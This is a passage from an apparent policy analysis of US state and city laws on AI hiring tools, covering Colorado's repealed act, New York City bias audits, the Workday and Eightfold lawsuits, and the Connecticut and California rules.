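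Crenshaw also objected to rules that would make employers name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker, and hand over final scores on request. He warned that people could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. He wanted the duties to apply no sooner than twelve months after the final rules were published. The department had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted, and that promise wouldn't bind it later. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups also asked for changes and more time at the October 26 hearing.

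EPIC, which filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thought the draft was too weak. It called the rules a positive step but warned that companies using these tools could still evade their responsibilities to Coloradans.

The department was still accepting comments on October 26, so employers will have little time between the final rules and the start date. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* describes the start date as depending on completion of the rules, but the statute's effective-date clause contains no such condition.

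### Did firms prepare for the 2024 act?

Firms had more than 20 months between the signing of the 2024 act and its original start date, which was enough time to test models, write documentation and set up risk programs. The statute and the comments on its replacement can't show how many did so, and law firms' guidance can't either, because it only records what lawyers recommended. For example, Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* advises companies to list their covered tools, draft notices and train staff before January 2027.

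Adoption of the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would be weak evidence by itself that Colorado's act changed what companies did. NIST published its framework in January 2023 and the ISO standard followed that December, both before Colorado passed its act. A vendor that obtained ISO certification in 2025 might have wanted to satisfy large customers or prepare for the EU's AI Act.

A vendor's statement that it had started testing a tool for discrimination because of Colorado's act would be better evidence. A website statement published before the repeal would also point to the 2024 act if it followed the act's wording, listing the vendor's high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of "algorithmic discrimination".

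Firms had good reasons to wait. Suppose a risk program costs $200,000 if a firm builds it early and $250,000 if it has to rush. (These numbers are invented.) If the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the law will take effect as written, waiting has an expected cost of $125,000. Building early is cheaper only if

early cost < probability × rushed cost

which here means a probability above 80%. Polis had expressed doubts about the act on the day he signed it, and legislators were trying to amend it within a year. A well-advised company could easily have put the chance below 80%.

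By the same reasoning, the preparations most likely to go ahead were probably those that would stay useful if the law changed. An inventory of AI tools is cheap and useful under almost any law. A description of a tool's uses and limits would have kept most of its value, because the 2026 law still requires one. A yearly impact assessment written to Colorado's specifications was a riskier investment, and the repeal removed the state-law reason to do one. A vendor that built a testing program only for the 2024 act can now save money by closing it, so a vendor that keeps its program through 2027 probably has other reasons, such as discrimination lawsuits or customer demand.

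### Why companies elsewhere fought a Colorado law

Companies have more reason to fight a state's rule when it spreads beyond that state. In the earlier cost example, a vendor had 1,000 customers, 80 of them in the regulated place, and compliance cost $100 per customer per year. If the vendor could easily limit compliance to those 80 customers, repeal would save it $8,000 a year. If keeping a separate version costs so much that the vendor complies everywhere, repeal would save it $100,000 a year, giving it 12.5 times as much reason to lobby in that state.

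Complying everywhere costs a firm k·n, while complying only for the regulated customers costs k·n·s. The first cost is 1/s times the second, so the ratio is largest for small states. If a vendor's customers were spread like the US population, a Colorado rule would cost it more than fifty times as much to apply nationally as to apply only in Colorado.

The people who would gain if a state's rule spread are much less likely to be heard than the companies that would pay for it. Vendors can send lobbyists to Denver or pay a trade group to do it. Applicants in Ohio who would benefit from a better model can't vote in Colorado, and few of them would know that its legislature was debating a rule.

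The groups that commented on the new rules fit this explanation. The Chamber represents more than three million businesses, most of them outside Colorado. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology and communications companies, warned in July that ambiguities in the new law could discourage AI innovation in Colorado.

But the act's reach beyond Colorado wasn't the only cause of its repeal. Polis had his own doubts and publicly supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which Weiser opposed. Colorado employers also faced direct costs under the 2024 act and would have had reason to object even if vendors had changed nothing in other states. CCIA complained that companies would have to follow different rules in different places, a separate concern from having to follow Colorado's rules everywhere.

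The delay also made Colorado's act less likely to gain the business allies Vogel described. No firm had to spend money to comply, so few had an investment to protect when the legislature reopened the act. New York City's auditors, by contrast, had a business to defend once the city's law was in force.

Business groups also cited looser rules elsewhere to argue for weakening Colorado's. CCIA asked the state to narrow its "materially influence" test, pointing to California's narrower one. In September, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the draft's definitions were broader than those in California, Connecticut and the EU's GDPR. If Colorado agreed, its rules would move closer to other jurisdictions' by becoming less strict, the opposite of a California effect.

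## How have vendors responded, and was state law the cause?

Colorado's act never took effect, so nobody saw how vendors would have complied. New York City's law did, and several vendors and their customers paid auditors to test hiring tools with the city's formula. State law explains much less of vendors' other actions. The best-documented pressure on them is a nationwide suit under older discrimination law against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organizations use.

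### What five vendors did

In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black compared five audits that employers had posted by September 2023, two months after the city began enforcement. Three named the tool. Bloomberg LP, the financial data company, tested an assessment called Plum on 7,930 applicants, and Morgan Stanley tested Eightfold's software on 263,064 applications. NBCUniversal posted an audit of SmartAssistant, a SmartRecruiters product, that combined 4.1 million applications to several employers. The Hartford and Frito-Lay didn't name their tools, and the law doesn't require them to.

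The table lists the three audits that named a tool, along with what HireVue and Workday did.

| Vendor | Response | Who it reached | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartRecruiters | Pooled bias audit of SmartAssistant, 2023 | NBCUniversal posted it; other customers could reuse it | Local Law 144 |
| Eightfold | Bias audit of its tool, 2023 | Morgan Stanley | Local Law 144 |
| Plum | Bias audit of its assessment, on 2022 data | Bloomberg LP | Local Law 144 |
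| HireVue | No facial analysis in new assessments from 2020 | All customers | Low technical value and public criticism |
| Workday | Confidential bias tests of its Candidate Skills Match feature | The product as a whole | Legal advice about the product |
| Workday | A switch that turns Candidate Skills Match on or off | Each customer decides | Unclear |

The SmartRecruiters audit comes closest to uniform compliance, because the vendor could give the same report to a customer in any state. The Eightfold and Plum audits show what one customer of each vendor did for New York, not what either vendor offered elsewhere. HireVue made its change for everyone, but no state law required it. Workday's switch makes segmentation by state easy, since an employer that hires only in New York could leave the feature off while one in Ohio turns it on. That doesn't mean Workday built the switch for this purpose.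 None of these entries shows a vendor changing a model because of a state hiring law.

The city's law almost certainly caused the three audits. Bloomberg, The Hartford and Frito-Lay used data from 2022, apparently to be ready for the original enforcement date of January 1, 2023. The method is better evidence than the timing. The auditors for Morgan Stanley and NBCUniversal both wrote that, in their professional view, the law did not prescribe the right measurement, but that they had followed it anyway. An employer testing purely for its own purposes would hardly have paid for a calculation its auditor disagreed with.

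The five audits also suggest that employers might prefer a vendor's shared audit to one of their own because it lets them avoid publishing low impact ratios based on only a few candidates. In the three audits with thousands of applicants or more, every published ratio was at least 0.82. The Hartford audited two jobs with 140 and 136 applications, and some groups with fewer than ten candidates had ratios as low as 0.33. In a group of eight people, selecting one more person raises the selection rate by 12.5 percentage points, so ratios for such small groups can vary widely by chance. The Hartford's auditor warned that they "may be volatile or meaningless".

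SmartRecruiters also stood to gain from NBCUniversal using its audit, because the report made the product more visible. But a customer may not be able to rely on a vendor's audit for long. James Sherer, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, told Fleischer-Black that a vendor's historical data lets a company use the tool in the first year, but perhaps not after that.

### What an audit of one component can miss

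A shared audit is most useful to customers when the vendor's tool does most of the screening, but often it doesn't. When several components contribute to screening, nobody can assess them for bias in isolation, a problem Sharma and Molamohammadi call "evaluation convolution".

Two hiring tools that each pass the four-fifths rule can fail it when used together. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs. One firm's parser correctly reads 90% of the men's résumés and 80% of the women's, a ratio of 0.89, perhaps because it handles career breaks badly. Another firm's ranking model then selects 50% of the remaining men and 44% of the remaining women, a ratio of 0.88. Together, the tools select 450 men (45%) and 352 women (35.2%), a ratio of 0.78, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

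The two ratios multiply, so each extra stage can make the combined ratio worse. Each firm could publish an accurate audit of its own component, but neither audit would include the combined ratio of 0.78.

The companies may also define fairness differently. In an example from Sharma and Molamohammadi, the parser's maker ignores protected traits, the ranking model's maker tries to equalize selection rates, and the employer sets a cutoff that meets the four-fifths rule. Each can say it met its own standard, but the combination may still discriminate. State laws add to the confusion because the parser's vendor might have a New York audit while the ranking model's vendor has paperwork written for Colorado, and no regulation explains how an employer should combine the two.

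An audit of Workday's Candidate Skills Match would cover only part of what a Workday customer might be using. That feature compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and returns a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". When Workday bought HiredScore in 2024, it gained Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. According to Workday's court filings, the two companies trained their features on different data. Workday's lawyers also told the court, without offering evidence, that another product, the Assessment Connector, gives employers access only to other companies' AI features.

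When an audit finds bias, it may still be unclear who can fix it, because the vendor controls the model and the employer sets the cutoff. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that the party with the legal duty to act and the party with the technical means often have no obligation to coordinate. An audit that finds bias might therefore lead to no redesign, even if everyone took it seriously. They also point out that vendors retrain and update their models continuously while the city requires only an annual audit, so a report can describe a version that customers no longer have. They recommend testing the whole system at least quarterly and recording which version was running for each decision.

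The study reviews literature and legal texts and doesn't measure any working system, so it can't show how often acceptable components combine badly. But it gives a good reason not to treat a vendor's audit as proof that its customers' hiring is fair.

### Human review and vendors' lobbying

Many employers decided that they didn't need an audit. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black that several clients set their audits aside after the city's final rules of April 2023 clarified that a tool's output had to outweigh other factors for the law to apply. These clients concluded that their recruiters were involved enough to keep them outside the law, and White didn't describe any change to the software.

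The description isn't always convincing. K.C. Halm, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, said that if a tool discards most applications and leaves only 30 for people to read, the employer has arguably relied on the tool's output alone. Jey Kumarasamy of Luminos Law acknowledged that recruiters often won't read the lowest-ranked applications, though he thought many employers could reasonably say that the tool didn't outweigh everything else.

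Vendors were among those who had lobbied to narrow the law's definition, and White's account shows that they benefited. When a customer drops its audit, the vendor no longer has to supply data, answer an auditor's questions or risk a bad public result.

HireVue had likewise supported Illinois's video interview law, which put most of its duties on employers, and trade groups wanted a narrower test of influence in Colorado. In all three places, industry favored rules that exempt tools with enough human involvement or put the work on customers.

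A large vendor may even want more states to pass a rule that it helped write. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing program costs $400,000 a year. That is $40 per customer for a vendor with 10,000 customers, but $2,000 per customer for a new competitor with 200. The large vendor would benefit from a model bill that required the tests it already runs, and it could tell hesitant buyers that its product complied with the law. This is close to Vogel's account of exporters that want their own government to adopt standards they have already met. Applicants might benefit too if the tests are good, but the vendor has an interest in a bill that accepts its tests whether or not they are.

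Another way to avoid the audit was to stop using the tools for New York jobs. Kumarasamy had seen employers discuss this but didn't know whether they went ahead, and the only documented case is the employer described earlier. But Keith Ybanez of Husch Blackwell said the city was too important economically for many companies to leave out. Sherer added that New York's applicants are unusually diverse, so removing them could worsen audit results elsewhere.

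Human review exempts a tool from several hiring laws, but it may not protect the vendor from a discrimination suit. A suit against Workday is now testing whether it does.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in federal court in California on February 21, 2023. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and he was rejected every time. He sued the vendor rather than the employers, under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

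The case was difficult to bring because those laws were written mainly for employers and employment agencies. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. Mobley had argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers, and she found that his allegations supported none of these theories. After he filed a more detailed complaint, she rejected the employment agency theory for good in July 2024, along with the intentional discrimination claims. She allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed, in which the plaintiff argues that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

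The surviving theory is that Workday acts as the employers' agent. Employers traditionally choose which applicants to reject, and if they hand that job to a vendor's software, the vendor can be liable for how the software does it. Judge Lin distinguished this from software that applies the employer's criteria "in a rote way". For example, software follows a hospital's criteria by rote when it rejects anyone without a nursing license, but it adds its own judgment when it grades each nurse's application as a strong or weak match.

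The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. It argued that a vendor can be an agent when an employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor administers, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*. Judge Lin accepted the theory without mentioning the EEOC's brief. She also found it plausible that software had rejected Mobley automatically, because some rejection emails had come outside business hours and within an hour of his application.

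On May 16, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025) to proceed as a nationwide collective action. People must choose to join a collective action, whereas a class action can include them automatically. The order covered people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and had been "denied employment recommendations".

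Workday replied that it doesn't recommend anyone, so the group had no members. Judge Lin answered that someone who got a "low" grade from Candidate Skills Match could count as a member. She wrote that the claim is more broadly that the software participates in the decision, even if it can't reject an applicant by itself. She left open whether any grade below "strong" amounts to a denied recommendation. Workday also warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but she didn't think the scale of the alleged discrimination was a reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

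An employer that avoids New York City's audit by having a recruiter weigh the score could therefore still be using a tool whose vendor faces a federal claim, which doesn't depend on where the applicant lives. If the plaintiffs proved that Candidate Skills Match disadvantages older people, Workday would have a reason to change it for customers in every state, regardless of state law. New York City's audits couldn't have revealed this problem, because they compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, not age.

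In July 2025 Judge Lin extended the collective to people whom HiredScore's features had scored, ranked or screened. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but she deferred that argument to a later stage. The lawyers then notified potential members, who had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026). More than 15,000 people joined.

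Workday also argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken that view, HR Dive (2026) reported. Judge Lin disagreed on March 6, 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. After years of work on the evidence, the age claim could still fail on appeal if a higher court accepts Workday's argument.

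### California law for applicants outside California

A ruling on June 22, 2026, may matter more for the spread of state rules. The plaintiffs had added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, the discrimination law that the Civil Rights Council's 2025 regulations apply to automated systems. Workday objected that many of the applicants lived and sought jobs outside California.

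Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* why Judge Lin let the claims proceed. Workday has its headquarters in California, and the plaintiffs alleged that it designs, maintains and controls its tools there, and that the scoring and rejection also happen there. If so, she reasoned, California law would be regulating conduct inside the state, wherever the applicant lives. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that made an employer's agent directly liable for its own part in the hiring. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to show first that a Workday customer in Ohio, for example, broke California law.

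At a hearing a week earlier, Judge Lin had called Workday's position "odd". If the applicant's location decided which law applied, she said, Workday would be subject to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world.

The ruling accepts the plaintiffs' allegations for now and doesn't find that Workday discriminated. If the ruling survives, though, California's law could cover applicants nationwide because Workday operates from California. This would differ from the two kinds of spread described so far, in which companies voluntarily follow a state's rule elsewhere or other states copy it.

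A nationwide change by Workday would then also be poor evidence of a California effect as defined here, because the company would be obeying a law that binds it. The law's reach would depend on where a vendor is based. HireVue, which is based in Utah, wouldn't face the same claim for an applicant in Texas merely because it sells the same kind of software. A vendor could try to escape the law by moving its engineers, but that would cost far more than adjusting a setting for customers in one state.

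### The evidence in late 2026

BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to pursue other claims as a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective. The proposed nationwide classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, with claims based on race, sex, age and disability.

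Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says each customer turns on and configures the features, so a court would have to examine, job by job, who acted as whose agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the age-discrimination collective.

The plaintiffs' declarations involve 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday also says that both groups rejected the applicants or didn't respond. That weakens the inference that its software caused the rejections, but it isn't a good test of age bias, because most applications fail at any employer. If the software cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 3% to 2%, he would still see almost nothing but rejections from both groups. A proper test would compare older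 and younger applicants for the same jobs at employers that used the feature.

The plaintiffs' expert didn't do this, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. The plaintiffs had tried to get more data, but on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday's standard contract says that the customer owns its content, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains, so the court found that Workday lacked the control over the data that the federal rules require. Some of the customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe this kind of stalemate in general terms, with each company seeing only its own part of the system. In this case, a contract term that looks routine has helped to prevent anyone from testing the whole system.

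Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She may find the customers' settings too varied for one case. In January she also questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle a class, saying the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". If she breaks up the collective, each applicant would have to sue alone, and Workday would have much less reason to change its products because of this suit.

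### Why a vendor might test and not publish

Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias. In June 2026, HR Dive quoted a Workday spokesperson as saying that the company rigorously tests its products under a "Responsible AI program" to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Outsiders can't check this because Judge Beeler also decided in the May ruling that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, covered the test data. Judge Lin upheld her decision on June 24.

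In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain what persuaded the court. Workday said that its lawyers had selected the test data, that the purpose was to get legal advice, and that it hadn't submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that Workday had advertised its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but the court held that merely mentioning the tests in public didn't waive the privilege.

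This is the most direct evidence of why Workday tested that feature, and it points to discrimination law rather than New York City's audit rule. Workday's account warrants some caution, because the company would probably have lost the privilege if it had run the tests for a regulator. HiredScore's record may be different, since the plaintiffs said that an external auditor had received data from 2023 tests of Spotlight. An outside audit in that year would be consistent with Local Law 144, though it could have had another purpose.

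The law firm Houston Harbaugh, which advises defendants, treats the ruling as a model. The firm's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* recommends that companies keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators, such as Local Law 144 audits. A company that follows this advice would have one set of results that it publishes where the law requires and another that its lawyers control.

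The ruling therefore gives vendors a new reason to segment. A vendor that runs New York-style audits for all its customers, including those in states that don't require them, creates results that a plaintiff in any of those states can probably demand. If it limits the audits to New York and does the rest of its testing through its lawyers, it can learn the same things about its model and keep them private. A vendor that expects to be sued may care more about that privacy than about the price of the audits.

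Confidential testing also has a drawback for the vendor. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company that uses favorable results to defend itself, as California's 2025 regulations encourage, risks having to disclose the data behind them. Some vendors may decide that a good public audit helps them more than secrecy. The privilege ruling comes from a magistrate judge and doesn't bind other courts, so a company with less careful records could lose the same argument.

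### The suit against Eightfold

Eightfold, whose software Morgan Stanley audited, faces a different kind of claim in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*. Job applicants allege that the company used AI to build reports on them without their knowledge or consent. According to HR Dive, they say it gathered personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked people by their "likelihood of success".

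The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes the question as whether AI scoring tools trigger reporting duties that applicants never learned about. Besides reports used for loans, the law covers reports that a company compiles about people for employers, such as background checks. An employer must tell the applicant that it will get such a report and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy. The applicant can also dispute errors with the company that compiled it.

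If a court decided that Eightfold's rankings are reports of this kind, applicants across the country would at once gain rights to notice, consent, access and correction, the rights that the cost model predicted would spread least. The plaintiffs don't need to prove discrimination to win them, but they do need to show that a hiring score counts as a consumer report and that Eightfold is in the business of supplying such reports. A vendor can answer that it only processes the employer's own files, which is why the allegation about outside sources is important.

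HR Dive described the case as ongoing in March 2026, and Mills still listed its theory as untested in October. The case already makes it harder to tell why vendors change their practices. If Eightfold or a competitor starts showing a consent form to applicants in every state in 2027, Colorado's new law and this suit will both be possible reasons. A form that asks for permission to obtain a "consumer report" would suggest the federal law was the cause, since Colorado's requires a notice that automated technology is in use.

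### Federal agencies, Europe and large customers

Federal discrimination law is still a reason to test for bias, but federal agencies have withdrawn much of their pressure to do so. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software, which it had cited when it supported Mobley. Mills reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that disparate impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

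Trump's order didn't stop private suits. Judge Lin allowed the nationwide collective against Workday about three weeks after he signed it, and her later rulings have mostly let the case continue. Workday still says it tests its products. The agencies' retreat has probably changed little for a company already in court, though it may have changed more for smaller vendors that haven't been sued.

The federal retreat in April 2025 offers a rough way to tell why vendors tested their tools. If they mainly feared federal agencies, some should have cut back afterward, and those that kept testing must have had other reasons. State law is one possible reason, and another is the example of Workday, which has spent almost four years defending itself. Cutbacks are hard to detect, however, because a vendor can end a confidential testing program without anyone noticing.

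The EU's AI Act may also have led vendors to publish documentation. It classifies recruitment and screening software as high-risk. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, its requirements for suppliers include representative data, a record of where the data came from, risk management and a formal assessment that the product conforms to the act. Employers must have a person oversee the software, monitor the results and tell applicants about the software. Many of these requirements resemble those in Colorado's 2024 act.

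The EU and Colorado dates also overlap. The EU's duties for hiring tools were originally due on August 2, 2026, about a month after Colorado's postponed start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. A vendor that wrote a risk management policy in 2025 could have had both laws in mind. For a vendor with many European customers, the EU law mattered more, and a policy written for it would stay in place after Colorado's repeal. A vendor that publishes a table of impact ratios by sex and race is more likely responding to New York City, which prescribes that calculation, than to the EU, which doesn't.

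Large customers can also demand tests or documents, whatever the law requires, but their influence varies widely. Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that customers depend heavily on the companies supplying the underlying systems, which depend little on any one customer. A small manufacturer can't expect Workday to rewrite a contract for it, though a bank that sends hundreds of thousands of applications through a vendor's model has a better chance. Even so, Sharma and Molamohammadi report that contracts rarely require a tool to remain fair after the vendor updates it, which suggests that many buyers either don't ask for this or don't get it.

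A customer's demand may itself come from a state or city law. Morgan Stanley hires in New York, so it had reason to want an audit of Eightfold's software. The audit doesn't show whether Eightfold then changed the model for the bank or for anyone else.

Customers can also leave a feature off. Of the roughly 600 employers in Workday's comparison, fewer than one in five had enabled any of the disputed features. Some of the rest may have been wary of the law, and others may have thought the features weren't worth using. If legal caution were the main reason, employers that hire mostly in New York, Illinois or California should be less likely to have enabled them than similar employers in Texas or Ohio. Workday presumably knows where its customers are hiring and which features they use, so it could check this.

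## Do other states copy these rules, and can one program satisfy them all?

Few vendors follow a hiring rule where it doesn't bind them, but a rule could still become national if other legislatures enacted it, as Vogel described. Several states have borrowed each other's definitions and notice duties. No state appears to have enacted New York City's mandatory independent audit, and most states that considered something like Colorado's 2024 act rejected or weakened it. An employer can build one program that satisfies all the current laws, but it has good reasons to keep parts of it local.

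### What other states copied and what they dropped

In December 2022 New Jersey legislators introduced a bill that went further than New York City's law. It would have barred vendors from selling a hiring tool in the state without a bias audit from the past year and required them to include yearly audits in the price. The bill expired when the session ended in January 2024, and later versions don't appear to have become law. In January 2025 the state's civil rights agency instead issued guidance applying New Jersey's existing discrimination law to automated tools.

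New York State hasn't followed New York City either. A 2023 bill would have required employers statewide to commission a yearly analysis of their hiring tools for discriminatory effects and publish a summary, but it failed. By then, state lawmakers had turned mostly to transparency in the government's own use of AI, as Maclachlan reported in *California's AI laws are setting national trend* (2025).

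Only Maryland has a law similar to Illinois's video interview law. Since October 2020, Maryland employers have needed a signed waiver from an applicant before using facial recognition in a job interview. Maryland's law covers only facial recognition and, unlike Illinois's, doesn't require employers to explain how the AI works.

Colorado's 2024 act closely resembled a bill that had passed Connecticut's Senate a few weeks earlier but then died in the House. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Texas legislators started from a similar draft, but the version their governor signed in June 2025 bans AI used with intent to discriminate, and a discriminatory effect alone doesn't prove a violation.

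Connecticut finally enacted a hiring law in May 2026, and it is the best evidence of what legislators now want to copy. From October 2027, employers will have to tell applicants the hiring tool's trade name and purpose, what personal data it analyzes and where the data come from. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, legislators dropped two requirements from earlier versions, which would have made employers tell applicants about a right to opt out of data processing and give the main reasons for a rejection. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* instead groups Connecticut with states that emphasize explanations and human review. The foundation's account is more specific because it compares the final law with earlier versions.

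Connecticut left out the compulsory audit but kept an incentive to test, because courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination claims. The law's discrimination provisions took effect in October 2026, a year before the notice duties. Those duties apply to tools "deployed on or after" October 1, 2027, in Moore & Van Allen's words, so an employer might argue that a tool it put into use in September 2027 is exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*.

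Colorado's 2026 law very probably borrows wording from California's privacy rules. California defines ADMT as technology that "processes personal information and uses computation" to replace human decisions. Colorado uses the same name for technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to produce an output, but its test of how far the tool affects a decision is much broader. Michael Manoukian, a lawyer who represents employers, told Maclachlan that other states borrow California's principles without adopting its laws wholesale. A vendor therefore can't assume that two laws with the same terms cover the same products.

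### California's two sets of rules

Two California agencies regulate hiring software, and an employer may not be covered by one agency's rules but still be subject to the other's. The Civil Rights Council approved its employment regulations in March 2025, and they took effect that October. They cover systems that make a decision or only help a person make one, according to Roberts (2025), in *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems*. A recruiter's involvement therefore doesn't remove the employer's duty to avoid discrimination.

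These regulations could affect the design of some products. The California Civil Rights Council warns that a puzzle game may be an unlawful medical inquiry if it elicits information about a disability. For example, a timed game that measures how quickly applicants click might reveal a motor disability. A vendor could redesign the game for all its customers or give Californians a different test.

The privacy agency's ADMT rules are narrower, and they became narrower during drafting. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which is close to Colorado's approach. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the opt-out had to be limited to decisions made without human involvement. The final rules use that limit for the whole definition of ADMT, though the agency may have had reasons other than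 CalChamber's request.

Faegre Drinker (2025) and Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describe three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it alongside any other information relevant to the decision, and have the power to decide differently. If any of these is missing, the tool is ADMT and the employer has duties to applicants from January 1, 2027.

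The employer's main duty is to give a detailed notice before or when it collects the data. Applicants can also ask how the tool processed their information and what output it produced. They can opt out of the tool, with two exceptions relevant to hiring. An employer can refuse the opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, or if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination. The second exception gives employers a reason to test their tools, since test results would be the obvious way to show that they qualify. Employers must also do a risk assessment when they use ADMT for significant decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

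### What happened to California's workplace bills

California's legislature has done more about firing than hiring. Its 2025 bill SB 7 would have required written notice to job applicants as well as employees, according to Ogletree Deakins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying its restrictions were too broad.

The sponsors returned with a narrower bill, SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. It doesn't require employers to give notice before using a tool, a requirement Newsom had considered burdensome, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). Employers may not rely on software alone to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as work product or witness interviews, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can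 Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Successive versions of CalMatters' digest show that legislators also removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages.

California's AB 1018 was the bill closest to Colorado's 2024 act. It would have placed duties on both vendors and employers, including impact assessments, and would have covered tools that only facilitate a decision. On August 30 it was awaiting a final Senate vote, according to CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026), and it died when the session ended, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. California therefore enacted no assessment requirement for hiring tools the year Colorado repealed its own.

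Labor unions may help spread the firing rules to other states. They won seven of the nine AI bills they sought in California, as Johnson reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). The head of the Massachusetts labor federation immediately called on her state to act, in a statement published by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). She and her California counterpart lead a national union task force on AI, so they can readily share bills. But the unions lack the kind of business allies Vogel describes, and they focus on people who already have jobs.

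### How California and Colorado differ

The ADMT duties in California and Colorado begin on the same day, but Colorado's cover far more hiring. California's duties don't apply if a recruiter carefully reviews an ADMT's ranking of applicants, while Colorado's still apply after that review if the ranking affected the result.

Colorado's standard for a proper human review closely resembles California's. But a California employer can avoid the ADMT duties by providing such a review before the decision, while in Colorado a rejected applicant can request one afterward, where commercially reasonable.

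Colorado's law requires vendors to give employers instructions for meaningful human review. An employer could use the same instructions to train recruiters in California. That training would help show that a person knew how to interpret the score, which could help the company stay outside California's rules.

The laws also cover different organizations. California's privacy rules apply to businesses that have more than about $28 million in yearly revenue, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They exempt nonprofits. Colorado has no size threshold and covers nonprofits, Zweifel-Keegan notes. A nonprofit hospital in Denver that uses software to rank nurses would have to give them notices and explanations. A secular nonprofit hospital in Los Angeles with the same software would not have to give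 either under the ADMT rules, though California's discrimination regulations would still apply to it.

Applicants get most of their information before the decision in California and after it in Colorado. Colorado's law mentions correcting errors, which California's ADMT rules don't, but California's rules let applicants see the tool's actual output.

### One job, four cities

Suppose a company has $200 million in annual revenue and staff in New York City, Chicago, Denver and Los Angeles. In January 2027, it advertises a fully remote analyst job attached to its Manhattan office. Software ranks 5,000 applicants from those four cities, and a trained recruiter reviews every ranking and can overrule it.

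| Applicant's city | Rule | Does human review remove the duties? | Duties if the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Local Law 144 | Only if the ranking doesn't outweigh every other criterion or overrule a person's conclusion | Yearly independent audit, published summary, notice |
| Chicago | Human Rights Act amendment | No | No discriminatory effect; notice of AI use |
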